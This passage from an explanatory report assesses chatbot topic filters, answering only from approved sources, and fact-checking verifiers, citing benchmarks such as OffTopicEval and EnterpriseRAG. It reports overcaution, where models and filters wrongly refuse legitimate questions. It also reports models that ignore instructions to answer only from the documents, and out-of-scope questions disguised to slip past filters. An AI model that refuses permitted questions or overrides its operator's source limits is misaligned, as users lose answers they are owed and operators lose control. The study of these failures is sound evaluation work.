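The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write system prompts, such as one for a healthcare policy assistant, and then equal numbers of questions on and off each prompt's subject. To vary the examples, they changed the length, style and language they asked for and added random seed words. This gave them more than 2 million pairs of a system prompt and a question. They trained two small classifiers on part of this data and tested every filter on 17,201 held-out pairs.

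One of the trained classifiers, a bi-encoder, embeds the system prompt and the question separately and learns how to compare the two. The other, a cross-encoder, reads them as a single text, so it can relate individual words in the question to individual words in the prompt. Each takes about 0.03 seconds per question on a modest graphics card, a negligible delay for the user.

The fine-tuned cross-encoder flagged 99% of the out-of-scope questions (recall), and 99% of its flags were right (precision). Plain cosine similarity between prompt and question had a precision of 97% but flagged only 42% of the out-of-scope questions.

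That low recall is partly due to the cut-off. Cosine similarity correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of on-topic and off-topic questions 89% of the time, so a stricter cut-off would have caught more out-of-scope questions but also wrongly refused more on-topic ones.

Training seems to matter more than the cross-encoder's design. Before training on the synthetic questions, the same cross-encoder had a precision of only 0.53, and refusing every question would score 0.50 because half the test questions are out of scope. Using a separate model to filter questions also seems to help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.91 when it was instructed to refuse off-topic questions, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 when it was asked only to label each question.

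The near-perfect scores come from a favourable test, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test questions. A classifier could do well by learning the kinds of off-topic question GPT-4o writes. Many of the synthetic questions are also easy to classify, such as a request for Python code sent to a healthcare policy assistant. The cross-encoder's recall was 0.94 and the bi-encoder's was 0.90 on 29,635 pairs of system prompts and questions written by Llama 3.1 405B. Chua and colleagues also took harmful requests from three outside collections and paired them with random system prompts, which makes nearly all of them off topic. The cross-encoder flagged 74% to 83% of these requests, depending on the collection.

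GovTech has used the filters internally since September 2024. Each classifier returns a probability that the question is off topic, and the operator sets the threshold above which the chatbot refuses to answer, typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Half of the questions in the GovTech test were out of scope, a far larger share than most chatbots receive. This affects the measured precision, which depends on the mix of questions as well as on the filter.

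GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse off-topic questions had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97. Suppose it receives 1,000 out-of-scope and 1,000 legitimate questions. It refuses 970 of the out-of-scope ones. If those are 94% of its refusals, it refuses 970 / 0.94, or about 1,032 questions in all, and 62 of them are legitimate. It therefore wrongly refuses about 6% of legitimate questions. For any test with equal numbers of each:

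false refusal rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

If the same filter receives 10,000 questions, of which 2% are out of scope, it correctly refuses 194 of those 200. It also refuses 6.2% of the 9,800 legitimate questions, or about 607. About three in four of the refused questions are therefore legitimate, and the filter's precision falls from 0.94 to 0.24 even though the filter has not changed.

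The share of messages that are out of scope depends on the service. In the Mayo Clinic exchanges described earlier, it was 6% (77 of 1,285). At that share, half of this filter's refusals would be mistakes.

The table applies the same calculation to each filter in the GovTech test. The last two columns are derived from the published precision and recall.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Legitimate questions refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes, if 2% of questions are out of scope |
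|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5.2% | 72% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction | 0.94 | 0.97 | 6.2% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini with an instruction | 0.85 | 0.91 | 16% | 90% |
| Similarity to six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 4.0% | 76% |
| Cosine similarity to the system prompt | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1.3% | 60% |
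| ColBERT v2, a text-relevance model, without training | 0.72 | 0.73 | 28% | 95% |
| Cross-encoder without training | 0.53 | 0.93 | 82% | 98% |

Even with the best filter, about one refusal in three would be a mistake. The share could be anywhere from 20% to 43%, because a precision reported as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995 before rounding. By the rule of three, an operator would need to test 3,000 legitimate questions without a single refusal to show that the false refusal rate is below about 0.1%.

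The filter with the better F1 score isn't always the better choice. In 10,000 questions with 2% out of scope, GPT-4o with an instruction would stop 110 more out-of-scope questions than cosine similarity would, but it would also turn away 480 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile if the out-of-scope questions are about drug doses, but probably not if they are about football.

### Real questions from a bank's users

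One test suggests that scores on synthetic questions overstate how well topic filters work. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built a filter for a JPMorgan Chase chatbot that answers common questions about a cash management product. They tested it on real questions that people had labelled, 154 as in scope and 46 as off topic.

The researchers trained the filter, a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, on 250 real in-scope questions and 250 off-topic ones written by a language model. To make the invented questions realistic, they had a second model try to distinguish them from real ones and explain its choices. A third model used those explanations to rewrite the first model's prompt. The researchers compared the filter with GPT-5.2, which they prompted but did not train for the task.

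| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for off-topic and in-scope questions. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the untrained model has the highest accuracy, even though its two scores are exactly what a filter would get by letting every question through.

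Together, the two scores also give a rough count of the questions of each kind that the other filters got right. GPT-5.2 must have caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic questions, while wrongly flagging about 12 of the 154 legitimate ones. The trained filter was clearly better, catching about 22 of the 46, but it wrongly flagged about 24 legitimate questions, or 16%.

The test covered one chatbot and a small sample, so the trained filter's true recall could be anywhere from about a third to three fifths. The researchers had another language model write GPT-5.2's prompt so that their own prompt-writing skill wouldn't affect the comparison. An operator who revised the prompt after looking at the model's mistakes would probably get better results. Still, GPT-5.2 is far larger than the trained filter, and its recall of about 4% is far below GPT-4o's 97% on the GovTech data.

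One likely reason is that real off-topic questions are closer to the subject. People who open a bank's cash management chatbot seldom ask about astronomy, but they may well ask about another of the bank's services. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, found that such closely related text is much harder to detect. They tried to recognise out-of-scope text from the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models as the models processed it. Separating different topics within a single collection was substantially harder than separating newsgroup posts from unrelated material such as film reviews. Results for the smaller model dropped sharply on a collection with 150 narrow types of request. Shaheen and Mendelson's explanation is that many of those requests activate the same internal features and so produce similar activity in the model.

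The ibuprofen question is therefore an easy case for the campus assistant. A question about another university's withdrawal deadline, or about the visa consequences of withdrawing, would test the filter better. An operator also has to decide whether such questions are in scope before anyone can count the filter's mistakes.

### OffTopicEval

How well a plain instruction works depends heavily on the model. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 21 made-up assistants, including a bank helper, a travel booking assistant and a medical scheduler. Each has a long system prompt giving its role, what it may and may not do, and the sentence to use when it declines.

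The English version of the benchmark yields three rates:

- **Acceptance** is the share of in-scope questions that the assistant agrees to answer. There are 50 for each assistant, or 1,050 in all.
- **Plain refusal** is the share of openly out-of-scope questions that it declines. These are 3,351 exam questions on subjects from abstract algebra to world religions.
- **Disguised refusal** is the share that it declines when the same exam questions have been disguised to look in scope.

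The overall score averages the two refusal rates and then takes the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate:

score = 2 × acceptance × refusal / (acceptance + refusal)

GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions. It refused 98.38% of plain out-of-scope questions and 63.35% of disguised ones, an average of 80.87%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate, 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87), or 89.04. The harmonic mean is high only when both rates are high, so an assistant that refused every question would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

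| Model | Weights | Acceptance | Plain refusal | Disguised refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Qwen-3 30B, thinking | Open | 82.10% | 99.52% | 93.10% | 88.64 |
| Mistral 24B | Open | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
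| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B | Open | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

The two best closed models scored about 97, while most small and open-weight models scored far lower. Lei and colleagues name Mistral 24B and Qwen-3 235B as the strongest open models, but in their own results the version of Qwen-3 30B that reasons at length before answering scored higher. Such reasoning did not consistently help. Qwen-3 32B refused 37.91% of plain out-of-scope questions with it and 96.52% without it. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

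Most models let disguised out-of-scope questions through more often than plain ones, and some open models refused almost none of the disguised ones. But ordinary users seldom disguise a question, so for many services the rates of accepting in-scope questions and refusing plain out-of-scope ones matter more than the overall score. Qwen-3 235B and GPT-4o mini have nearly the same overall score, but Qwen-3 handled about 99% of both in-scope and plain out-of-scope questions correctly, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of in-scope questions.

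The same problem appears at the top of the table, where the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than half a point. Opus wrongly refused 2 of the 1,050 in-scope questions, while Gemini wrongly refused 55. If 2% of 10,000 questions were out of scope and none were disguised, Opus would wrongly refuse about 19 questions and correctly refuse about 190. Gemini would wrongly refuse about 510 and correctly refuse about 200.

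The plain questions are an easy test, since few people would mistake an algebra problem for a banking enquiry. GPT-5 wrote the in-scope questions, and three people checked each one and replaced any that did not clearly belong to its assistant's subject. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the borderline cases that seem to cause trouble in real use. All the questions are also multiple choice, a format chatbot users rarely use.

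Most of these results are for single messages. Lei and colleagues tested models in a human resources assistant just after the models had answered a disguised out-of-scope question. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 52.99% of plain out-of-scope questions, down from 99.60%, and Qwen-3 30B refused 80.64%, down from 99.90%. Mistral 24B stayed above 99%. So one lapse can weaken an instruction for the rest of a conversation, at least in some models. A separate classifier that reads each message on its own should not have this weakness, but it may misclassify a follow-up such as "and for half-term courses?", which has no clear subject. The Protein Data Bank's help desk uses a model to rewrite follow-ups as complete questions before it searches.

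### Longer instructions and reminders

Lei and colleagues also tested how much of the system prompt a model needs by splitting each prompt into eight parts and adding them one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18.38% of plain out-of-scope questions with only the first part, 84.64% with six parts and 70.69% with all eight. Its acceptance of in-scope questions fell only from 99.52% to 96.29%. A sentence or two stating the chatbot's purpose is evidently a weak filter on this model. Mistral 24B already refused 88.90% of plain out-of-scope questions with the first part alone. The full prompt raised that rate to 99.86% but lowered acceptance of in-scope questions from 90.57% to 71.73%.

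A short reminder had equally uneven effects. The researchers added it after the user's question, telling the model to go back to its system prompt and decide whether to answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, plain refusals rose from 69.73% to 98.40% and disguised refusals from 4.21% to 85.43%, while acceptance fell by just over one percentage point. GPT-5 changed only modestly, with acceptance falling from 99.05% to 98.19%.

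On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder cut acceptance of legitimate questions from 96.67% to 56.57%. It raised refusals of disguised out-of-scope questions from 37.32% to 93.81%, but the model already refused 98.86% of undisguised ones, which left little room for improvement. If a service received 10,000 questions, 2% of them out of scope and none disguised, the reminder would stop about two more out-of-scope questions and turn away nearly 4,000 more legitimate ones. Asking the model to restate the question in its shortest form before deciding reduced acceptance less, to 81.93%.

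These results make it risky to copy a prompt from one chatbot to another, or to keep it unchanged when the operator moves to a new model. The operator needs to remeasure both refusals and acceptance each time. The reminder would have looked like a success on Flash-Lite in a test made up only of out-of-scope questions.

Training the answering model itself to turn away out-of-scope questions did not work either. Lei and colleagues trained two open models on 2,000 examples from ten invented assistants. The rate of plain refusals fell from 94.22% to 53.58% for Gemma 3 27B and from 59.57% to 2.91% for Qwen-3 4B. Training on synthetic questions did improve GovTech's classifiers, but classification was their only task.

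### Refusals and true answers

None of these scores measures whether a chatbot's answers are true. The GovTech and JPMorgan filters only label questions. OffTopicEval counts an in-scope question as a success if the assistant accepts it, so an assistant that answered every in-scope question wrongly and refused all others would score 100.

An out-of-scope answer is not necessarily false. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform's assistant answering a question about treatment. The answer could breach regulations or professional norms even if it is technically correct. An operator may therefore have good reason to block such an answer even when it contains no error.

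In a side experiment, Lei and colleagues checked five open models' answers to the exam questions. The models correctly answered 81% to 85% of the plain versions and 67% to 71% of the versions disguised for the bank assistant. Blocking 100 out-of-scope answers to the plain questions would therefore prevent only about 15 to 19 wrong ones.

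## Does confining a chatbot to approved sources reduce incorrect answers?

A topic filter only determines which questions a chatbot should attempt. To make the answers more accurate, operators usually confine the chatbot to approved sources by combining RAG with an instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, so the restriction works only as far as the model follows the instruction.

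In small studies, chatbots confined to approved sources gave far fewer incorrect answers than unrestricted ones when the sources covered the question, partly because they refused to answer some questions. When the sources lack the answer, some models decline nearly every time and others hardly ever do.

### Six cancer chatbots

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025), a study from Japan's National Cancer Center, compared six chatbots, three built on GPT-3.5 and three on GPT-4. With each model, one chatbot answered from the centre's public website, the Cancer Information Service, one from the top results of a Google search, and one without supplied sources. The study used a standard prompt to instruct the models to use the supplied text and to admit when they did not know.

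The researchers prepared 62 questions in Japanese. They based 31 on pages of the approved site and 31 on posts to a public question forum, after confirming that the site did not cover the forum questions. Each chatbot received each question once between May and September 2024, which produced 372 responses.

The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information, or an unsupported claim, even a hedged one, that could cause medical harm. For example, when asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, three of the chatbots without the approved site named turkey tail, which the researchers marked as a hallucination because no medical evidence supports the claim. They classified 51 hallucinations as clear factual errors and 25 as confident statements without evidence.

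Those counts are approximate. They add up to 76, but the results tables contain 72, and the paper is inconsistent about who graded the answers. Its abstract describes two clinicians working independently, while its methods describe one reviewer with hospital experience who consulted a senior physician about ambiguous cases.

The published rates are hallucinations as a share of all questions, including those the chatbot refused. On covered questions, the rates are 0% (GPT-4) and 6% (GPT-3.5) with the approved site, and about 40% without sources. The paper also reports how many questions each chatbot answered, so the rate per answer can be calculated. Both sets of figures count the same 256 responses as answers: 149 without problems, 35 unclear and 72 hallucinations.

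| Source and model | Faulty answers, covered questions | Faulty answers, uncovered questions | Rate per question | Rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved site, GPT-4 | 0 of 22 | None answered | 0% | 0% |
| Approved site, GPT-3.5 | 2 of 30 (7%) | None answered | 3% | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 13% | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 11 of 22 (50%) | 23% | 28% |
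| No sources, GPT-4 | 12 of 31 (39%) | 11 of 31 (35%) | 37% | 37% |
| No sources, GPT-3.5 | 15 of 31 (48%) | 10 of 31 (32%) | 40% | 40% |

On questions that the approved site covered, using it made a large difference by either measure. The zero for GPT-4 is based on only 22 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 13%. Google results also helped on these questions. The two chatbots using Google results gave 5 faulty answers out of 42, and the two using the approved site gave 2 out of 52, but this difference could be due to chance.

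The choice of source made a clearer difference on questions the approved site did not cover. Both chatbots confined to that site declined all 31. The Google chatbots gave faulty answers to 19% (GPT-4) and 35% (GPT-3.5) of them. The GPT-4 rate was lower than without sources, but both Google chatbots refused many of the questions, and when they did answer, they were wrong at least as often as the chatbots without sources. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search results contained misinformation, though they did not check the pages.

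### How much of the gain came from refusing?

Without sources, GPT-4 gave faulty answers to 23 of the 62 questions. With the approved site, it gave none but left 40 questions unanswered. The site did not cover 31 of those 40, and refusing them prevented the 11 faulty answers GPT-4 had given to uncovered questions. The other 9 refusals were among the 31 covered questions, 12 of which had received faulty answers without sources. If the 9 refused questions would have received faulty answers at that same rate, refusing them prevented about 3.5 more (9 × 12/31), and better answers account for the remaining 8.5.

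| Source and model | Questions refused | Faulty answers avoided | By refusing | By answering better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved site, GPT-4 | 40 | 23 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Approved site, GPT-3.5 | 32 | 23 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 32 | 15 | 11.9 | 3.1 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 12 | 11 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

The split is rough because a model may tend to refuse the harder questions. GPT-4 refused 9 covered questions, which could have included anywhere from none to 9 of its 12 faulty answers on that half. Better answers could therefore account for between 3 and 12 of the 23.

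Of the 31 questions that the approved sources did not cover, GPT-4 without sources answered 20 with no hallucination, although some of those answers were vague. The confined version refused all 31, which avoided 11 faulty answers but also lost the other 20. A cancer service may well accept this trade-off, since its users can ask a doctor instead.

GPT-4's 9 refusals to answer covered questions are harder to justify, because the approved site had the answers. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search failed or the software had indexed the pages badly. However, GPT-3.5 used the same site and refused only one covered question, so GPT-4 may also have applied the instruction more strictly.

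With the approved site, GPT-4 answered 36% of all questions, but that figure depends on the fact that the researchers made half the questions unanswerable. If the site covered 90% of users' questions and GPT-4 still answered 71% of those, it would answer 64% overall.

### Newer models and other specialised chatbots

Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 40% error rate without sources is high by current standards. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put the same 61 questions to ordinary ChatGPT in December 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o, and in August 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Two urologists rated 53 answers fully accurate the first time and 57 the second.

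Those questions were in English and the urologists defined an error differently, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Japanese ones. Still, the model got only 4 of 61 questions wrong, so approved sources would have had fewer errors to correct. The four errors concerned cancer staging, stage-specific treatment and the use of radiotherapy. Current guidelines cover these topics in detail, so a good source document might have helped.

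Two other hospital studies found large gains over older unrestricted models. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York built an assistant that answers from its own database of herbs and dietary supplements. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* (Hou, Gubili and colleagues, 2026) compared it with nine general-purpose models available in April 2025. Reviewers who did not know which system had written each answer rated the assistant correct in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 16 of 26 for the best general models. Its answers were about as complete as the best competitors' (22 cases against 23). Every question concerned a herb in the database, so the result does not show how the assistant would handle one that was not.

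At the Charité hospital in Berlin, patients awaiting hip replacements asked ChatGPT questions with a doctor present. For 12 patients, the doctors told ChatGPT to use only the clinic's own document, while another 12 used ChatGPT without it. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, found faults in 5 of 52 answers with the document and 15 of 39 without it.

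Length probably explains part of that difference, since answers averaged 91 words with the document and 283 without it. The rate of faulty answers per 1,000 words was 1.1 with the document and 1.4 without it. This comparison is somewhat biased against the document, because a long answer with several faults counts only once.

Four of the five remaining faults came in answers to questions that the document did not cover. ChatGPT filled the gaps despite an explicit instruction to use only the document. The doctors rated two of the five faults "alarming", compared with one of the 15 faults from ordinary ChatGPT.

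### When the search returns poor evidence

When a search fails, the model can decline, answer from memory, or treat an unsuitable passage as evidence.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts check the search results and answers for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a medical licensing exam. The search covered a broad medical collection rather than one operator's approved pages. Only 21.8% of the passages ranked in the top 16 were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage in the top 16.

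With these passages, 62% of GPT-4o's 200 answers were factually correct, compared with 68% when it answered from memory. In one case, it described 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined whether it was safe. When asked whether a poison ivy rash is contagious, Llama 3.1 8B received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and used some of that material in its answer.

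Poor searches also led to omissions. The experts had listed the facts each answer needed. When the search found no support for a fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without a search. It apparently left out things it knew because the passages did not mention them.

Better searching helped, but less so for stronger models. Kim and colleagues had the model rewrite each question before searching and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. On 1,278 published clinical cases, ordinary search lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points compared with no search, while the improved search lowered it by 1.0 point. They suggest that strong models have already learned most of what a general medical collection contains. That explanation would not apply to a local fact such as a university's withdrawal deadline, which a model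 is unlikely to have learned in training.

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the quality of the evidence matters. The study gave 25 models 104 multiple-choice questions. Its system broke each question into parts and searched Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, several times before the model answered. A radiologist judged the retrieved evidence clinically relevant for 48 questions. The published counts allow accuracy to be calculated separately for those 48 and the other 56.

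| Model | Correct with relevant evidence (48 questions) | Correct without it (56 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 (94%) | 47 (84%) |
| o3 | 46 (96%) | 45 (80%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 (92%) | 45 (80%) |
| Ministral 8B | 33 (69%) | 36 (64%) |
| Average of 25 models | 80% | 70% |

Difficulty probably explains little of this gap, because the questions with poor evidence do not seem to have been much harder. Without search, the models averaged 68% on the questions with relevant evidence, which implies about 67% on the others. Searching therefore added about 12 percentage points when it found relevant evidence and about 3 when it did not.

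Wind and colleagues report a 3% hallucination rate for GPT-5, but they count only wrong answers given despite relevant evidence, and divide them by all 104 questions. GPT-5 gave 3 such answers and another 9 wrong answers when the evidence was poor, so it was wrong on 12 of the 104 questions (11.5%).

By these counts, if GPT-5 had declined every question without relevant evidence, its error rate per answer would have fallen from 11.5% to 6%. It would have withheld 9 wrong answers and 47 right ones, and answered only 46% of the questions.

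The trade-off would probably be less severe in a chatbot that answers open questions, where a model cannot pick the right option by elimination. The radiologist also applied a strict standard, rejecting any evidence that included incorrect or off-topic material. Some of the rejected evidence must have been useful, because the same radiologist answered 53 of the 104 questions correctly before reading what the system had found and 71 afterward.

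### Do models decline when the answer is missing?

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could follow such a rule, using questions from the logs of companies' assistants in China. In 227 cases, the documents were on the right subject but lacked the information needed for an answer. Only 12 of these gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers created the other 215.

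The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined in 42.7% of these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 33.6%, GPT-4.1 in 10.1%, and the weakest, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in 6.6%. These classifications come from an LLM judge, whose labels matched those of human experts on 87% of a sample.

Miao and colleagues describe the Qwen3 model as hallucinating in 93.4% of cases, but not all of those responses were false. Their grading rules count any answer from the model's own knowledge as a failure to decline, even if it is correct. The figures therefore measure how often models stayed within their documents, not their error rate.

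Some test prompts told the models what to do when information was missing, but this made little difference to how often they declined to answer. Models declined significantly more often with such a rule in only 2 of 13 comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined slightly less often. The prompts with and without the rule contained different questions, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

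These results look very different from those of the Japanese study, where the confined chatbots declined every question their sources did not cover. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The Japanese chatbots had a short instruction and a website that did not cover the topic. The company assistants had documents closely related to the question, and a missing detail in a relevant document is harder to notice than a missing topic. The assistants' instructions also contained about eight separate requirements on average, such as a format, a tone and a rule for citations.

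Models can also refuse too readily. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tested models in Japanese and English, found that many gave plausible answers without evidence, while some refused questions that the supplied passages did answer. The paper suggests that a model may refuse when it struggles to work out an answer from the text.

A passage with a wrong answer poses a further problem because the model has to recognise that the evidence is bad rather than absent. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this with small models and 1,000 questions. Replacing two of five useful passages with irrelevant ones reduced accuracy on answered questions only slightly, from 56.9% to 54.9%. But when the researchers changed the answer in a passage to a plausible wrong one and surrounded it with irrelevant text, prompting the models to decline to answer did not work reliably.

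### Search tools that report a failure

Another approach is to have the search tool report that it found nothing. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this with 557 questions and 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question twice, once with the full collection and once after deleting every passage that contained the answer. In the second run, the search tool either returned the nearest remaining passages as usual or sent a short message saying it had found no reliable results.

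At first, the researchers had the tool send this message on every unanswerable question, simulating perfect detection of failed searches. Two Qwen3 models then declined 97% of those questions on average, up from 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 57%, up from 28%. Across the three models, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% of the unanswerable questions. Instructing a model in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when it had no evidence had a much smaller effect: the models declined 32% of questions on average, up from 24%.

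The wording of the message affected how often Haiku declined to answer. On one of the two question sets, it declined 34% of unanswerable questions when the message said that the search had failed, and 70% when the message also suggested answering "unknown". Returning the irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning had almost no effect.

In practice, the tool has to detect failed searches itself. The researchers tried several detectors, and the table gives results for the smaller Qwen3 model. Each cell has two figures, one for Natural Questions and one for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. A flag means the tool reported at least one failed search while answering the question.

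| Detector | Unanswerable questions flagged | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% | 0% / 0% |
| Statistics of the search scores | 16% / 37% | 26% / 26% | 5% / 7% |
| Relevance model, looser cut-off | 46% / 61% | 45% / 45% | 8% / 11% |
| LLM judging each passage | 61% / 71% | 54% / 57% | 28% / 34% |
| Perfect detection | 100% / 100% | 91% / 97% | 0% / 0% |

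The LLM judge caught the most failed searches but also flagged about three in ten answerable questions, so most of its flags could be mistakes, as with topic filters. If 10% of questions were unanswerable and the judge performed as it did on Natural Questions, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

Wrongly flagging an answerable question loses a correct answer only if the model would have answered it correctly. With the LLM judge, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one percentage point on each set. The larger Qwen3 model lost 3.5 points on one set and 8 on the other. Haiku lost less than one point on Natural Questions but almost 9 on HotpotQA, where the judge flagged 52% of the answerable questions.

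The newest models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, largely ignored the tool. They declined 1.4% of unanswerable questions with the ordinary search and 3.2% with perfect failure messages. They answered from memory instead, and were right on 39% of the questions. Such answers may be useful from a general assistant, but a chatbot confined to approved sources is not supposed to give them, and its users cannot check them against the documents.

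The system-prompt instruction worked better on these two models, raising the share of questions they declined to 17%. For Opus 5.5, however, it mostly removed correct answers. On Natural Questions, the share that Opus declined rose by 21 percentage points, while its correct answers from memory fell by 19 points and its wrong answers by only 2. The automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong, so the true gap between those two declines may be smaller. Despite the instruction not to guess, Opus still gave a wrong answer to about half of the unanswerable questions.

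## How well do fact-checking layers recognise unsupported statements?

Models often answer from memory even when their instructions forbid it, so chatbots rely heavily on the verifier in the fact-checking layer to catch unsupported statements. On questions from the RAGTruth benchmark, the best trained detectors catch about three quarters of the faulty answers and wrongly flag 5% to 9% of the sound ones. A general-purpose model with a simple prompt catches nearly all of the faulty answers but also flags about half of the sound ones. Verifiers of every kind have done worse on medical text.

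### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about recovering from a hernia operation. According to the hospital's leaflet, patients should keep the dressing dry for 48 hours and not drive for at least two weeks, and a nurse removes the stitches after one week. The model drafts this answer: "Keep the dressing dry for 48 hours. You can drive after one week and swim after three."

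The layer first splits the draft into single claims that each make sense on their own. For example, "swim after three" becomes "patients can swim three weeks after a hernia operation". *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that does this one sentence at a time. Its splitting step keeps negations, quantities and other qualifiers, because removing a phrase such as "at least" changes a claim's meaning. The model that splits the answer doesn't receive the documents, so they cannot influence how it words the claims.

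The layer then finds the text relevant to each claim. Yu and colleagues slide a window of 25 sentences across the passages the chatbot already retrieved. The medical system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* runs a new search for every claim and retrieves seven passages each time. A new search takes more computation, but it could find a second leaflet that covers swimming.

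Next, the verifier scores how well the text supports each claim, and the layer flags any claim that scores below a threshold. The scores here are invented.

| Claim | Relevant text in the leaflet | Support score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dressing dry for 48 hours | The same instruction | 0.97 | Passes |
| Patients can drive after one week | No driving for at least two weeks | 0.03 | Flagged (contradicted) |
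| Patients can swim after three weeks | None | 0.20 | Flagged (absent) |

With a threshold of 0.1, the layer would still stop the driving advice but let the swimming advice through. A single score also doesn't show whether the source contradicts a claim or merely omits it. Some verifiers label the two cases separately, but not very reliably. The checker built by Yu and colleagues correctly labelled only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source.

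Most fact-checking layers flag the whole answer if any claim fails, which increases false alarms. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40% of answers that contain ten claims, all of them supported.

A claim can also depend on sentences that are far apart, for example if the leaflet gives the driving rule on one page and an exception for keyhole surgery on another. Yu and colleagues therefore check each claim a second time against the full text. On 408 answers, the second check raised the share of faulty answers caught from 66% to 72%, with almost no change in precision. When the same model, GPT-4o mini, was given the whole answer and asked to mark the faults in one step, it caught 63% and was much worse at locating the faulty words. The full procedure cost about one US cent per answer.

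### Six kinds of verifier

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim follows from the passage. Many also estimate the probability that the passage contradicts the claim, and the probability that it does neither. AlignScore, one of the verifiers that NeMo Guardrails supports, is a similar model. These models are small and fast, but they can lose accuracy when the subject or length of the text differs from their training data.

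LettuceDetect takes the question, the documents and the answer together as input and labels each word of the answer as supported or unsupported. In the hernia answer, it could mark "one week" and leave the rest of that clause unmarked. It does not return the passage that justifies each label. In the 408 answers, 91% of the text it marked was faulty, but it marked only 13.5% of all the faulty text.

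MiniCheck is a small model trained to score how well a document supports a sentence. It works better when given the whole document than when given one piece at a time. It can fail completely on unfamiliar material. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, tested it on answers to programming requests. Half the answers contained an error, and MiniCheck had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which is what a verifier would get by flagging every answer.

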